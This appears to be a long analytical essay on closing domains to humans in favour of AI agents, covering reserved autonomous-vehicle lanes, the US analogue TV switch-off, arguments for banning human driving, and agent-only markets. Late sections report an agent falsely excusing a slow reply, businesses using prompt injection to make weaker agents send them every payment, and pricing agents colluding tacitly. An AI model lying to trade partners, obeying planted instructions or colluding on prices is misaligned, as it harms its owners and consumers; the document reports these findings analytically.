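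| Lanes in total | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 33% | 43% | 47% |
| 4 | 25% | 33% | 38% |
| 6 | 17% | 23% | 26% |

A better lane has a higher threshold because it takes more cars to fill. The threshold is lower on a wider road because one lane makes up less of it.

Ivanchev, Knoll and colleagues (2017), in *Potentials and Implications of Dedicated Highway Lanes for Autonomous Vehicles*, derive the same condition from the time gaps between cars. They assume 1.8 seconds for a human driver and 1 second for an automated car, so k is 1.8. For Singapore, where roads have 3.14 lanes on average, they report a threshold of 45.2 per cent, although the formula gives 1.8/(1.8 + 2.14), or 45.7 per cent. More importantly, 3.14 is the average for the whole road network, whereas the study reserved lanes only on expressways. In their simulation, the reserved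 lanes filled at between 40 and 50 per cent adoption, so the formula was still a good rough guide.

That simulation covered 309,000 vehicles in Singapore's morning rush. Reserving a lane on every expressway made journeys about 25 per cent faster for automated cars and about 7 per cent slower for the rest. The average commuter did better without reserved lanes at every adoption share, although the difference became very small above the threshold. On a two-lane road, the simplest case that Ivanchev and colleagues work out by hand, travel times are exactly the same with and without the reserved lane once that lane is full.

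Reaching the balance point therefore means only that the reserved lane no longer makes the road worse than an open one. To make the road better, automated cars would have to do something there that they can't do in mixed traffic, such as travelling in tight platoons. Ivanchev and colleagues leave out the benefits of platoons, but they also leave out the delays from cars changing lanes to reach the reserved one.

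Below the adoption threshold, reserving a lane mainly hurts human drivers, including some who never use the expressway. In the simulation, many drivers left the expressways for other major roads, and a few moved to smaller streets. Reserving a lane therefore pushes traffic onto roads that have no reserved lanes.

### Why the thresholds vary so much

Gutesa (2020), in *Impact and Implementation of Reserved Lanes for Automated Driving*, shows that the adoption needed to justify a reserved lane depends on how heavy traffic is. The study used 110 simulation runs to compare two stretches of US-1, a New Jersey main road with traffic lights, with and without reserved lanes at 11 adoption shares from zero to 100 per cent. In lighter traffic, Gutesa recommends one reserved lane from 10 per cent adoption and a second from 50 per cent, but in congestion none until adoption passes 60 per cent, because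 the ordinary lanes have no capacity to spare.

Neither figure is firm. In the conclusion, Gutesa puts the benchmark for lighter traffic at 30 per cent, not 10, and reports almost no improvement from a reserved lane below 20 per cent. In congestion, the lanes hardly helped even above the threshold. On the first stretch, at automated shares of 60 to 90 per cent, automation cut travel time by 5.9 to 7.4 per cent with reserved lanes and by 5.7 to 7.8 per cent without them.

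On motorways, the number of lanes matters roughly as the balance condition predicts. Chakraborty, Rey and colleagues (2019), in *Freeway network design with exclusive lanes for automated vehicles*, cite Talebpour and colleagues' simulation of Chicago roads, in which reserved lanes showed potential benefits above 30 per cent adoption on a four-lane road and above 50 per cent on a two-lane road. With k = 1, the formula gives 25 and 50 per cent. The benefit was greatest when automated cars could choose whether to use the reserved lane, so reserving a lane for them doesn't mean they should have to stay in it.

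A lane can also attract too many vehicles. *Towards Hybrid Traffic Laws for Mixed Flow* (2025) found the lowest delay when about 20 per cent of vehicles could use a restricted lane. At 40 per cent or more, merging became inefficient and slowed traffic across the road. *Highway Managed Lane Usage and Tolling for Mixed Traffic Flows* (2024) compared ways of allocating and pricing a lane and found that exclusive use performed badly at 40 per cent adoption. Above 70 per cent, the choice of policy made little difference, so closure at that level may be harmless but also achieves little.

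Experience with real lanes is still very limited. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes large projects as still under discussion in several countries. Japan began trials in March 2025 on part of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, where automated lorries have priority in one lane on weekday nights. Priority is a weaker measure than closing the lane to human drivers, and the trials run when the road has spare capacity.

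Chen and colleagues tested how people drive beside a reserved lane. They put 63 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator and assigned each to a motorway with one of three reserved-lane layouts or none. The layout had no detectable effect on safety margins, and it changed travel time by no more than five seconds in each 1.5-kilometre section. This is mildly reassuring about human behaviour, but the drivers were university students and each drove alone among simulated vehicles, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a reserved lane would clog a real motorway at rush hour.

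### Closure raises the adoption share

All these thresholds take the adoption share as given, but a reserved lane gives people a reason to buy an automated car. Chakraborty and colleagues model this by letting travellers choose between automated and human-driven vehicles based on travel time. They then look for the best places to put reserved lanes on three invented motorway networks. They find that reserving as many lanes as possible doesn't always minimise total travel time, even though travellers can switch to automated vehicles in response.

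Because of this feedback, a road that waits for a threshold before reserving a lane might never reach it. Ivanchev and colleagues mention that policymakers could use the faster journeys as an incentive to adopt automated cars, and Dresner and Stone make a similar point about junctions that favour them. In Singapore, though, the incentive would come partly from slowing everyone else's journey, so people who can't afford an automated car would be worse off and gain little from the policy. *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning* argues that junctions should share the benefits evenly, partly because favouring automated cars could turn the public against them.

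The efficiency calculations can't settle that dispute. They add up minutes without regard to who loses them, and they leave out people who can't switch at all. (They also leave out the moral argument that human drivers should go because they are dangerous, which doesn't depend on how well traffic flows.)

### Coverage: the end of analogue television

The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 told US television stations to end analogue broadcasts by 31 December 2006, but it allowed extensions in any local market where 15 per cent or more of households weren't ready. A household was ready if it had a digital television, a converter box for an old one, or a cable or satellite service that carried the local digital channels. In effect, more than 85 per cent of households in a market had to be ready before extensions were ruled out on these grounds.

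The test protected people for as long as it applied, but it made the end date very uncertain. Households had little reason to buy new equipment while their old televisions worked, and many markets were clearly going to miss the target. The result also depended on which households the government counted. In 2004, officials at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, proposed counting cable customers whose provider converted digital signals back to analogue. This would have brought markets to 85 per cent much sooner, even if no household bought new equipment.

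Congress dropped the test in early 2006 and set a fixed date of 17 February 2009 for full-power stations. It also funded coupons worth $40 each towards converter boxes, and each household could request two. The coupon programme ran short of money in January 2009, leaving more than a million households on a waiting list, so Congress moved the date to 12 June and provided more funds. The government also paid for telephone support and for people to install boxes in homes. According to Nielsen, which measures television audiences, about 5 per cent of households were completely unready at the start of February and about 2.5 per cent just before the switch in June.

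The fixed date ended with far better coverage than the threshold had required. At exactly 85 per cent coverage, a switch-off in 2009 would have cut off about 17 million of the country's 114 million households with televisions, but the actual number was under 3 million. I doubt the date alone would have achieved this. People had a credible warning and help paying for a simple fix, and Congress postponed the switch-off when the money ran out.

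The government also had an unusually good reason to close the old system, because analogue broadcasts occupied radio frequencies that it wanted for the emergency services and mobile networks. In 2008 it raised about $19 billion by auctioning some of those frequencies. That was several times what it needed to compensate the people harmed by the closure, since the coupon programme had a budget of a little over $2 billion.

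### What carries over to agent-only protocols

The television test counted households, and a coverage test for an agent-only service should do the same rather than measure traffic. On Moltbook, registered agents far outnumbered their owners, so counting accounts would have greatly overstated how many people had an agent. An average can also hide gaps in coverage among particular groups. The 1997 law applied its test market by market, and in 2009 Nielsen found that Black and Hispanic households were more likely than average to be unready for the switch-off. An operator could similarly check whether older or poorer customers have agents before it removes the page they use.

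The efficiency evidence applies to other domains only if people use up something that agents need. Human drivers take up road space, and analogue television took up radio frequencies. A person browsing a web shop takes almost nothing from an agent buying through an API. The shop may save money by no longer maintaining the page, but there may be no level of adoption at which closing it improves the service for agents. The case for closing a domain to people is stronger where everyone has to wait for the slowest participant, as in an auction that can't close until each bidder has replied. Even there, the hybrid junction suggests the milder remedy of making allowances for people only when they are present.

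Where people get in the way, the harm will vary with demand, as it did on US-1, so a fixed adoption percentage is a poor trigger for permanent closure. An operator could reserve a market for agents at its busiest times and admit people at others, or do the reverse if people most need the market when it is busy. Japan's night-time lane works on this principle, and so does Dresner and Stone's plan to change the traffic lights as the number of human drivers falls.

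A converter box is a poor analogy for an agent. The box let a household watch the same programmes on the same television, and it made no decisions. An agent has to interpret what its principal wants and choose among offers, perhaps with a bias towards whoever built it. It may also cost money every month. Giving everyone a free agent would restore access to the goods, but people would still be unable to deal for themselves. The switch-off closed television only to old equipment, so it is a better precedent for retiring an outdated file format than for excluding human customers. A service that wants to exclude them would need a parallel channel for them as well as a subsidy.

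An operator should also measure adoption before it announces a closure. If it shuts its website when 40 per cent of customers have agents, it may find a year later that 95 per cent of them do. That figure would include customers who got an agent only because there was no other way in, and omit those who left instead.

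## Whether greater safety justifies banning people

Road crashes kill about 1.35 million people a year, and most crashes involve human error. If driverless cars would kill far fewer, that is a reason to ban people from driving. Philosophers and lawyers have debated such a ban for about a decade.

### The case for a ban

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in 2017 that it is wrong to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers. Once the cars put third parties at less risk than human drivers do, they think the law should forbid people to drive. A third party here is anyone other than the person who chose to drive. William Ratoff, who opposes a ban, reconstructs their reasoning roughly as follows:

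1. Everyone has a right that others not put them at needless risk.
2. A risk is needless if some other activity offers the same benefits without it.
3. Once driverless cars are safer, affordable and widely available, people who drive themselves put others at needless risk.
4. The law may therefore ban human driving, as it already bans drunk driving.

In his 2016 Verdict column *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?*, the law professor Michael Dorf bases his argument on the number of lives saved rather than on a right. He adds that two driverless cars about to collide can coordinate how they swerve, while a driverless car about to hit a human driver can control only its own movement. Müller and Gogoll (2020) also favour banning manual driving from regular traffic, but they would leave enthusiasts some room to drive.

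*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, by Bhargava and Berkey, gives the most careful account of when people would be obliged to give up ordinary cars for driverless ones. Driverless cars must be as easy to obtain, cost about the same, serve people's purposes as well and put others at less risk. The main premise is that if two means to an end are equally available, effective and costly, nobody may choose the one that puts others at significantly higher risk of death or injury. Bhargava and Berkey support it with the example of a drunk person, who must find a lift or wait, even if that is inconvenient, because driving home would endanger others. Switching to a driverless car that met all four conditions would be a smaller burden than finding a lift or waiting.

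Bhargava and Berkey also compare a ban on selling new manual cars with compulsory vaccination, because in both cases one person's refusal reduces the protection others get. They quote estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States at 10 per cent adoption, 9,600 at 50 per cent and 21,700 at 90 per cent. Every ten percentage points of adoption would therefore save about 2,100 more lives a year between 10 and 50 per cent, and about 3,000 more between 50 and 90 per cent.

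The comparison with vaccination is weakest for the last few drivers. Herd immunity to very contagious diseases requires vaccinating 90 to 95 per cent of people, and once a population reaches that level, some people can refuse without ending the immunity. The road estimates stop at 90 per cent, so they don't show how many lives a ban on the remaining drivers would save.

### Does driving wrong anybody?

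Ratoff (2022) starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, interpreted as a limit on what the state may forbid:

1. The state may forbid an activity only if it violates the rights of third parties.
2. People who drive instead of using a driverless car violate nobody's rights.
3. The state may therefore not require people to use driverless cars.

Ratoff accepts that such drivers create needless risk, but thinks only a significant needless risk violates anyone's rights. Someone who jogs on the pavement instead of a treadmill might knock a passer-by over, yet we don't think joggers wrong passers-by.

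Ratoff compares two choices to show that driving is also below the threshold. Going for a drive for pleasure instead of staying at home exposes others to the full risk of a human-driven trip. Driving to work instead of taking a driverless car adds only the difference between that risk and the smaller risk of the same trip in a driverless car. If the pleasure drive violates nobody's rights, the drive to work can't either.

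Bhargava and Berkey avoid this conclusion by accepting, in a footnote, that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong already. Their position is consistent, but anyone who argues for a ban this way must also object to something almost everyone now thinks is acceptable.

Ratoff also appeals to how small the risk of driving is. In 2014, 32,675 people died on American roads, where vehicles travelled 3,026 billion miles. Ratoff gives this as one death per 1.08 million miles, but it is one per 93 million, so the risk is even smaller than Ratoff thought. Still, a small risk per trip isn't enough to rule out a ban. A drunk driver ten times as dangerous as the average driver would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone on a ten-mile trip, and Ratoff agrees that the law should forbid drunk driving.

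The analogy between human driving and drunk driving holds if we judge a choice by how many times more dangerous it is than the alternative, but not if we judge it by how much risk it adds. Suppose an ordinary trip with a sober driver carries a risk of X. However safe driverless cars become, choosing to drive instead adds at most X. A drunk driver who is ten times as dangerous as a sober one adds 9X.

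Dorf argues in a Verdict column that the alternative matters because regulators raise their standards as safer equipment appears. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, but nobody would now let a driver rely on hand signals. That reasoning seems right for turn signals, which are cheap and leave people free to drive. A ban takes away that freedom, so it must save more lives to be justified.

Supporters of a ban can also reject Ratoff's first premise and hold that the state may act whenever enough lives are at stake. Ratoff objects that this would justify prosecuting people who attempt suicide, if that saved lives. But a state can count the risks people impose on others without counting the risks they take themselves. Dorf uses this distinction to separate driving, which endangers others, from riding a motorcycle without a helmet, which mainly endangers the rider, though Dorf notes that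 even a rider's death can leave orphans.

### The newest safety figures

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has the largest safety record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison group is all human drivers of passenger vehicles in those areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

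| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. Waymo's cars also had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. The results for pedestrians and cyclists are the most relevant to a ban, because they were outside the car and had no say in who drove it.

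The human rate for injury crashes includes a correction for the estimated 32 per cent that are not reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked Waymo's safety record from outside the company in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read reports of Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The difference was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 3 per cent worse.

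Some of the gap may have causes other than better driving. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, so its cars may have spent more time on slow roads.

### Which drivers, which roads and which cars

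Both comparisons include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A careful driver could fairly object to losing the right to drive because of other people's recklessness. Sparrow and Howard accept that a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes, so a machine could be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. They reply that engineers would soon make machines safer than most drivers too, and that governments should in any case aim to save the most lives.

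Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers accounted for 28 per cent of American road deaths in 2016. As a rough adjustment, we can remove the same share of crashes, but no miles, from Waymo's human comparison group. Waymo still has 75 per cent fewer injury crashes and 93 per cent fewer serious ones. To match its record on serious crashes, sober, attentive drivers would have to be about 19 times as safe as the average driver. Waymo is therefore probably safer than they are on these roads.

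A milder rule than a ban would require people to drive safer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. It had 86 and 90 per cent fewer than people driving the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking. These figures imply that people in the newest cars had only about 14 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 20 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so better equipment closes a small part of the gap with Waymo.

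The evidence doesn't cover all roads. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities in it get very little snow. It also includes too few miles to measure deaths separately. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers, they would have only about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. A city that wanted to close its own surface streets would have much better evidence than a government that wanted to ban human driving nationwide.

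One company's safety record is also weak evidence about another's cars. Studies of crash rates can cover only the operators that publish their mileage, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and the others don't, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The differences between companies could be very large. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

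Waymo's safety record comes from roads full of human drivers, so it doesn't test Dorf's claim about cars that coordinate with one another. Sparrow and Howard go further and suggest that a ban could save lives even before driverless cars are safer in mixed traffic, provided they would be safer with no people driving. This would be hard to establish, as they concede, because a government would have to close the roads to human drivers to find out.

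Waymo's safety record also comes from a system that includes people. Its cars can ask a remote worker for help in unusual situations, and the company says this is part of why it has been able to expand safely. The figures therefore support removing the driver, but not everyone who can help the car.

### The same driver in every car

Sparrow and Howard observe that cars running the same software effectively have the same driver. They raise this to explain who would need insurance, but it also means that one fault or cyberattack could affect thousands of cars at once. Bhargava and Berkey argue that a ban is easier to justify than compulsory vaccination because passengers face the same kind of risk as before, only less of it. That overlooks the possibility that a whole fleet could fail together, as human drivers almost never do. Because such a failure is rare and hasn't happened yet, we can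 learn little about it from an average crash rate.

An operator can also withdraw its whole fleet as a precaution. Cruise withdrew all its driverless cars in 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Its customers could still drive or find a human driver. If a city had banned human driving and relied on one company, the same decision could have stopped much of the city's transport.

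A city could reduce the risk of one software fault affecting many cars at once by requiring several suppliers with independently written software, and by making them test each update on a few cars first. Markets face a similar risk when many agents share a model. Keeping human drivers in reserve would be less reliable because people lose their skill when they stop practising, as Sparrow and Howard expect.

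### What people would lose

Driving also matters to people for reasons other than transport. *A Future without Human Driving* (Seidman and Gaon, 2020) describes it as a form of self-expression and one of the most widely shared social experiences, in which people of every age and temperament have to accommodate one another. The driving licence, it adds, is probably the most widely held licence that governments issue. The paper treats these as reasons to introduce a ban gradually rather than reject it.

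Bhargava and Berkey reply that the pleasure of driving is a small loss compared with the danger to others, and that enthusiasts could still use private roads and racetracks. A racetrack would preserve the pleasure and the skill, but it wouldn't let anyone travel across the country without depending on a company's software. That freedom is harder to replace, and it will matter more to people who distrust the company.

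The cost of a substitute is a more immediate obstacle. Even if driverless and ordinary cars have the same price, someone who already owns an ordinary car may save a lot by keeping it. Bhargava and Berkey therefore oppose an immediate ban on driving. They would first ban sales of new ordinary cars, while letting people drive and resell existing ones for a time. They suggest offering tax credits for driverless cars or buying back ordinary ones until prices become comparable.

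They judge the cost separately for each person. Paying 25 per cent more for a trip may be a modest sacrifice for a rich person but not for a poor one, so wealthy people would have a duty to stop driving first. A law could hardly apply that test to every trip, which is a good reason to combine a ban on new sales with subsidies.

Bhargava and Berkey limit their argument to Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere, in any conditions, without human attention. According to IIHS, none exist yet. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they drive themselves only within set areas and conditions, and Waymo sells rides rather than cars. Its service may meet the safety condition on some streets, but it doesn't yet offer most drivers a replacement for their own car.

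Driverless taxis help people who can't drive. Waymo quotes organisations for blind people and people with epilepsy that welcomed its services in Texas. But these passengers would benefit just as much if other people were still allowed to drive.

### When the argument applies elsewhere

The safety case for banning human drivers is that their mistakes can kill people who never agreed to the risk. A person who shops badly in an agent marketplace mostly wastes their own money, and one who posts on an agents' forum usually endangers nobody. The operators of these sites can't justify excluding people on the same grounds, though they may have other reasons, such as speed or research.

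In trading, whether greater safety justifies a ban depends on whose money is at stake and how much. A private investor who loses to faster machines bears most of the loss, so banning them for their own good would be paternalistic. A fund manager risks other people's savings, but the clients can move to an automated fund if they prefer. A mistaken order large enough to move prices could hurt investors who never dealt with the trader, but an exchange could limit the size of orders from both people and agents instead of banning people.

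Content moderation affects third parties, because a moderator may remove a harmless post or leave a threat online. Showing that machines do it more safely is difficult. People can usually agree on whether a crash happened, but they disagree about which posts are harmful, so someone has to define an error before anyone can compare error rates. The strain of looking at disturbing material is a risk to the moderators themselves, which is a reason to let them refuse the work but not to forbid them to do it.

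Cyber defence is the closest of the three to driving. If an attack can spread in seconds, waiting for a person to approve a block may expose every customer whose data is on the network. This could justify excluding people from the decision to block, but not from slower decisions such as when to reconnect the network. An automated defender can also harm third parties, for example by cutting off a hospital's systems. Its operator would need a record of how it performs on similar networks, including how often it blocks something it shouldn't.

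## Markets in which only agents trade

Safety rarely justifies closing a market to people, so an operator who wants to close one needs to show that people get better deals when only agents trade, or equally good deals for less effort. Since 2025, researchers have run several markets in which agents did all the trading, some with invented goods and some with people's own belongings.

### From instruction to delivery

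An agent-only trade starts when a person tells an agent what to buy or sell and on what terms. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded employees' belongings, the AI model Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic used the answers to write each agent's instructions.

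In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from Microsoft, a customer's agent finds businesses to trade with by querying a directory, which returns their names and descriptions. The agent can then message any business to ask about things its description omits, such as whether a restaurant has parking.

If a business can help, its agent sends a proposal listing items, quantities and prices. The customer's agent accepts by sending a payment that identifies the proposal. Neither the customer nor the business has to approve anything, although a designer could add an approval step.

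People become involved again at delivery. When the participants in Project Deal met to swap their goods, one discovered that his agent had bought a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. He would probably have spotted the problem immediately if the agent had shown him the listing. But the agents never checked back with their owners after the interview, so nobody could correct a misunderstanding before the handover.

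### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. AI agents traded for them on Slack, the company's messaging software. A program repeatedly picked an agent at random, which could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. People did not intervene once trading started. Afterwards, each employee received a gift card for $100, plus what their agents had earned and minus what the agents had spent.

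The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus versions was real, meaning that people would hand over the goods. Participants learned which one after answering a survey about all four.

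In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The average deal was worth about $21.50, and each person took part in just over five deals on average. The agents bargained entirely in ordinary language, with no set procedure. People rated the deals as fair on average, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

The agents had listed more than 500 items, so at most about 37 per cent of the listings led to a deal. It's impossible to tell whether that is a good result, because the employees never tried to sell the same things themselves. The employees were also volunteers trading with colleagues, so they had little reason to cheat. Even so, one agent, while arranging for its owner's colleague to spend a day with a dog, apologised for a slow reply and falsely blamed it on moving house. That did no harm, but a false claim about a bicycle's condition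 could have.

### What a weaker agent costs

Anthropic used the two mixed versions to estimate what people gained by having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
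| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The price estimates compare sales of the same item in different versions of the market. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The typical effect was 12 or 13 per cent of the average price, which was $20.05. Someone who made five deals through Haiku would have lost about $13 on prices and missed some deals.

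Another comparison in the results shows a larger gap but is less reliable. Buyers with Haiku paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while buyers with Opus paid them $18.63. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 gap between sales of the same item, so much of it probably reflects differences in what the two groups bought. Even the smaller estimates may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

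The participants barely noticed any of this. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. Opus users rated their satisfaction with individual deals 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Only 28 people did the ranking, too few to rule out that some of them noticed. They were also ranking whole bundles of goods, and someone might reasonably prefer a bundle that cost a few dollars more but included a better book. The fairness ratings are harder to interpret. They averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, Haiku's losses in the two roles would have cancelled out in the average.

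Still, these people saw the results of all four markets side by side, and 11 of the 28 preferred the weaker agent's work. A customer of a real market would see only one result. In a market open to people, the customer could ask a seller for a price and compare it with what their agent had paid. An operator that closes the market removes that check and would need to replace it, for example by publishing the prices of similar deals.

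Some people would accept a worse deal to avoid haggling. Shahidi and colleagues expect demand for agents to depend partly on how users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort agents save them. Giving up thirteen dollars to avoid an afternoon of bargaining may be reasonable, but people can make that choice only if they know what they are giving up.

Careful instructions didn't make up for a weaker model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but they had also started with asking prices about $26 higher, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard paid no less than others. The agents were capable of following instructions, since one participant asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout.

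The evidence about instructions is weaker than the evidence about models. The company assigned models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, and those who asked for hard bargaining may have differed in other ways.

### Project Swap and the limits of a short interview

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel in which the company itself varied the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor to try to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

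Each participant and their agent also ranked the same ten books. The two rankings agreed on 61 per cent of pairs, which is not much better than guessing, since that is about 27 of the 45 pairs and a guess would match 22 or 23. Anthropic considers the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Some of the disagreements may not matter, because the measure gives a pair of books that someone likes almost equally the same weight as a favourite paired with a book they would hate.

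The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. A stronger bargainer can't fix that and may only get someone an unwanted book sooner.

The easiest remedy may be to involve the owner again. Before agreeing to a trade, an agent could find three books it could get and ask its owner which one they would like. The market would still be closed to people, but the owners would make the final choice. This would slow trades down, which hardly matters for summer reading.

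Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiation results more than the instructions did. The researchers set the instructions this time, so this is better evidence that people can't compensate for a weaker model by giving it good instructions. An operator that wants a fair market might therefore have to give everyone the same model.

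### Magentic Marketplace

Project Deal and Project Swap involved small groups with no professional sellers. Microsoft built Magentic Marketplace to study larger markets in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. The published experiments from October 2025 used invented restaurants and building contractors, with either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses.

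Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The researchers measured the customer's gain from a purchase as:

U = V × F − P

V is the value of getting everything the customer asked for and is set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. Suppose a meal costs $10 on average, so V is $20. A customer who pays $9 at a restaurant with the right dishes and outdoor seating gains $11. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the customer loses $9.

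When the directory returned the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total gain possible. With an ordinary text search, the commercial models did worse, but they still beat a simple rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored everything else, so asking questions evidently helped. The baselines didn't include human shoppers, so the results don't show whether people would have gained or lost by handing over the task.

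These agents did worse when they had more options, even though an agent ought to be better than a person at considering many. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Depending on the model, they chose the first of three proposals 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. This is harmless if the offers are equally good, but if they aren't, a business gains more from replying quickly than from improving its food or cutting its prices.

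This habit could close a market to people even if no rule excluded them. A restaurant owner who answered messages personally would almost never reply first, so customers' agents would pass over even an excellent offer. Models released since Microsoft's test may be less likely to take the first offer. A market operator could also solve the problem by making agents wait a set time and then compare every offer that had arrived.

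The researchers then let businesses cheat. Some claimed awards they hadn't won, invented reviews or spread scare stories about competitors. Others used prompt injection, planting text disguised as an instruction to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that had planted the instructions. A weak agent could therefore cost its owner far more than it did in Project Deal, where nobody tried to cheat.

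### Collusion among pricing agents

Sellers' agents could also keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Tacit collusion means that sellers avoid undercutting one another without communicating, because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Suppose n identical sellers share a profit of Π in every period while prices stay high. A seller that undercuts the others takes almost all of Π once and then earns nothing, because they retaliate. If a dollar in the next period is worth δ dollars today, keeping prices high is worth this much to each seller:

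(Π/n) × 1/(1 − δ)

That is at least as much as the one-off gain of Π if:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers can sustain high prices if δ is at least 0.5, while ten need 0.9. Collusion is therefore harder with more sellers, but it is easier when they respond to each other's prices faster. If a seller values a dollar in a year's time at 95 cents today, δ is 0.95 when rivals change their prices once a year and about 0.9999 when they change them every day. Agents can respond within seconds, which leaves almost no time to profit from a price cut. The formula ignores the difficulty a large group would still have in settling on a high price in the first place.

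Earlier pricing programs learned by trial and error, using Q-learning. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that these programs often needed long training and that competitors might exploit them. A language model can instead start from written instructions. In an early experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, agents using GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and apparently harmless changes to their instructions strongly affected how far above that level the prices rose.

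Newer experiments cover more models. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine in markets with two or three sellers. One model kept its prices above the Nash price in both cases. At the Nash price, no seller can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The most collusive model's written reasoning included a stated intention to cooperate, but the collusion did not depend on anyone reading it.

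Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports collusion, sabotage and failures to coordinate in experiments with groups of Claude agents. It predicts that some institutions will become agent-only because agents outcompete people on speed or cost. According to the formula, collusion is easiest to sustain under these conditions.

Most of these experiments may overstate the danger of collusion because their agents are so similar. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that earlier studies typically used identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, whereas real firms would use different models, prompts and information. It tests whether collusion survives such differences, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. In the formula above, one impatient seller can break an equal split. In a market with two sellers,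 a seller with a δ of 0.3 does better by undercutting, however patient its rival is.

This creates a problem for an operator that gives everyone the same model to prevent unequal bargaining, because doing so also makes the sellers more alike. The operator could instead guarantee every buyer a good model and encourage sellers to use different ones.

The experiments don't show that agents collude more than people would in the same market. Human sellers also watch each other's prices, and many already use software to set their own. But if an operator worries about collusion, excluding human sellers seems strange, since a newcomer who ignores the going price can bring it down.
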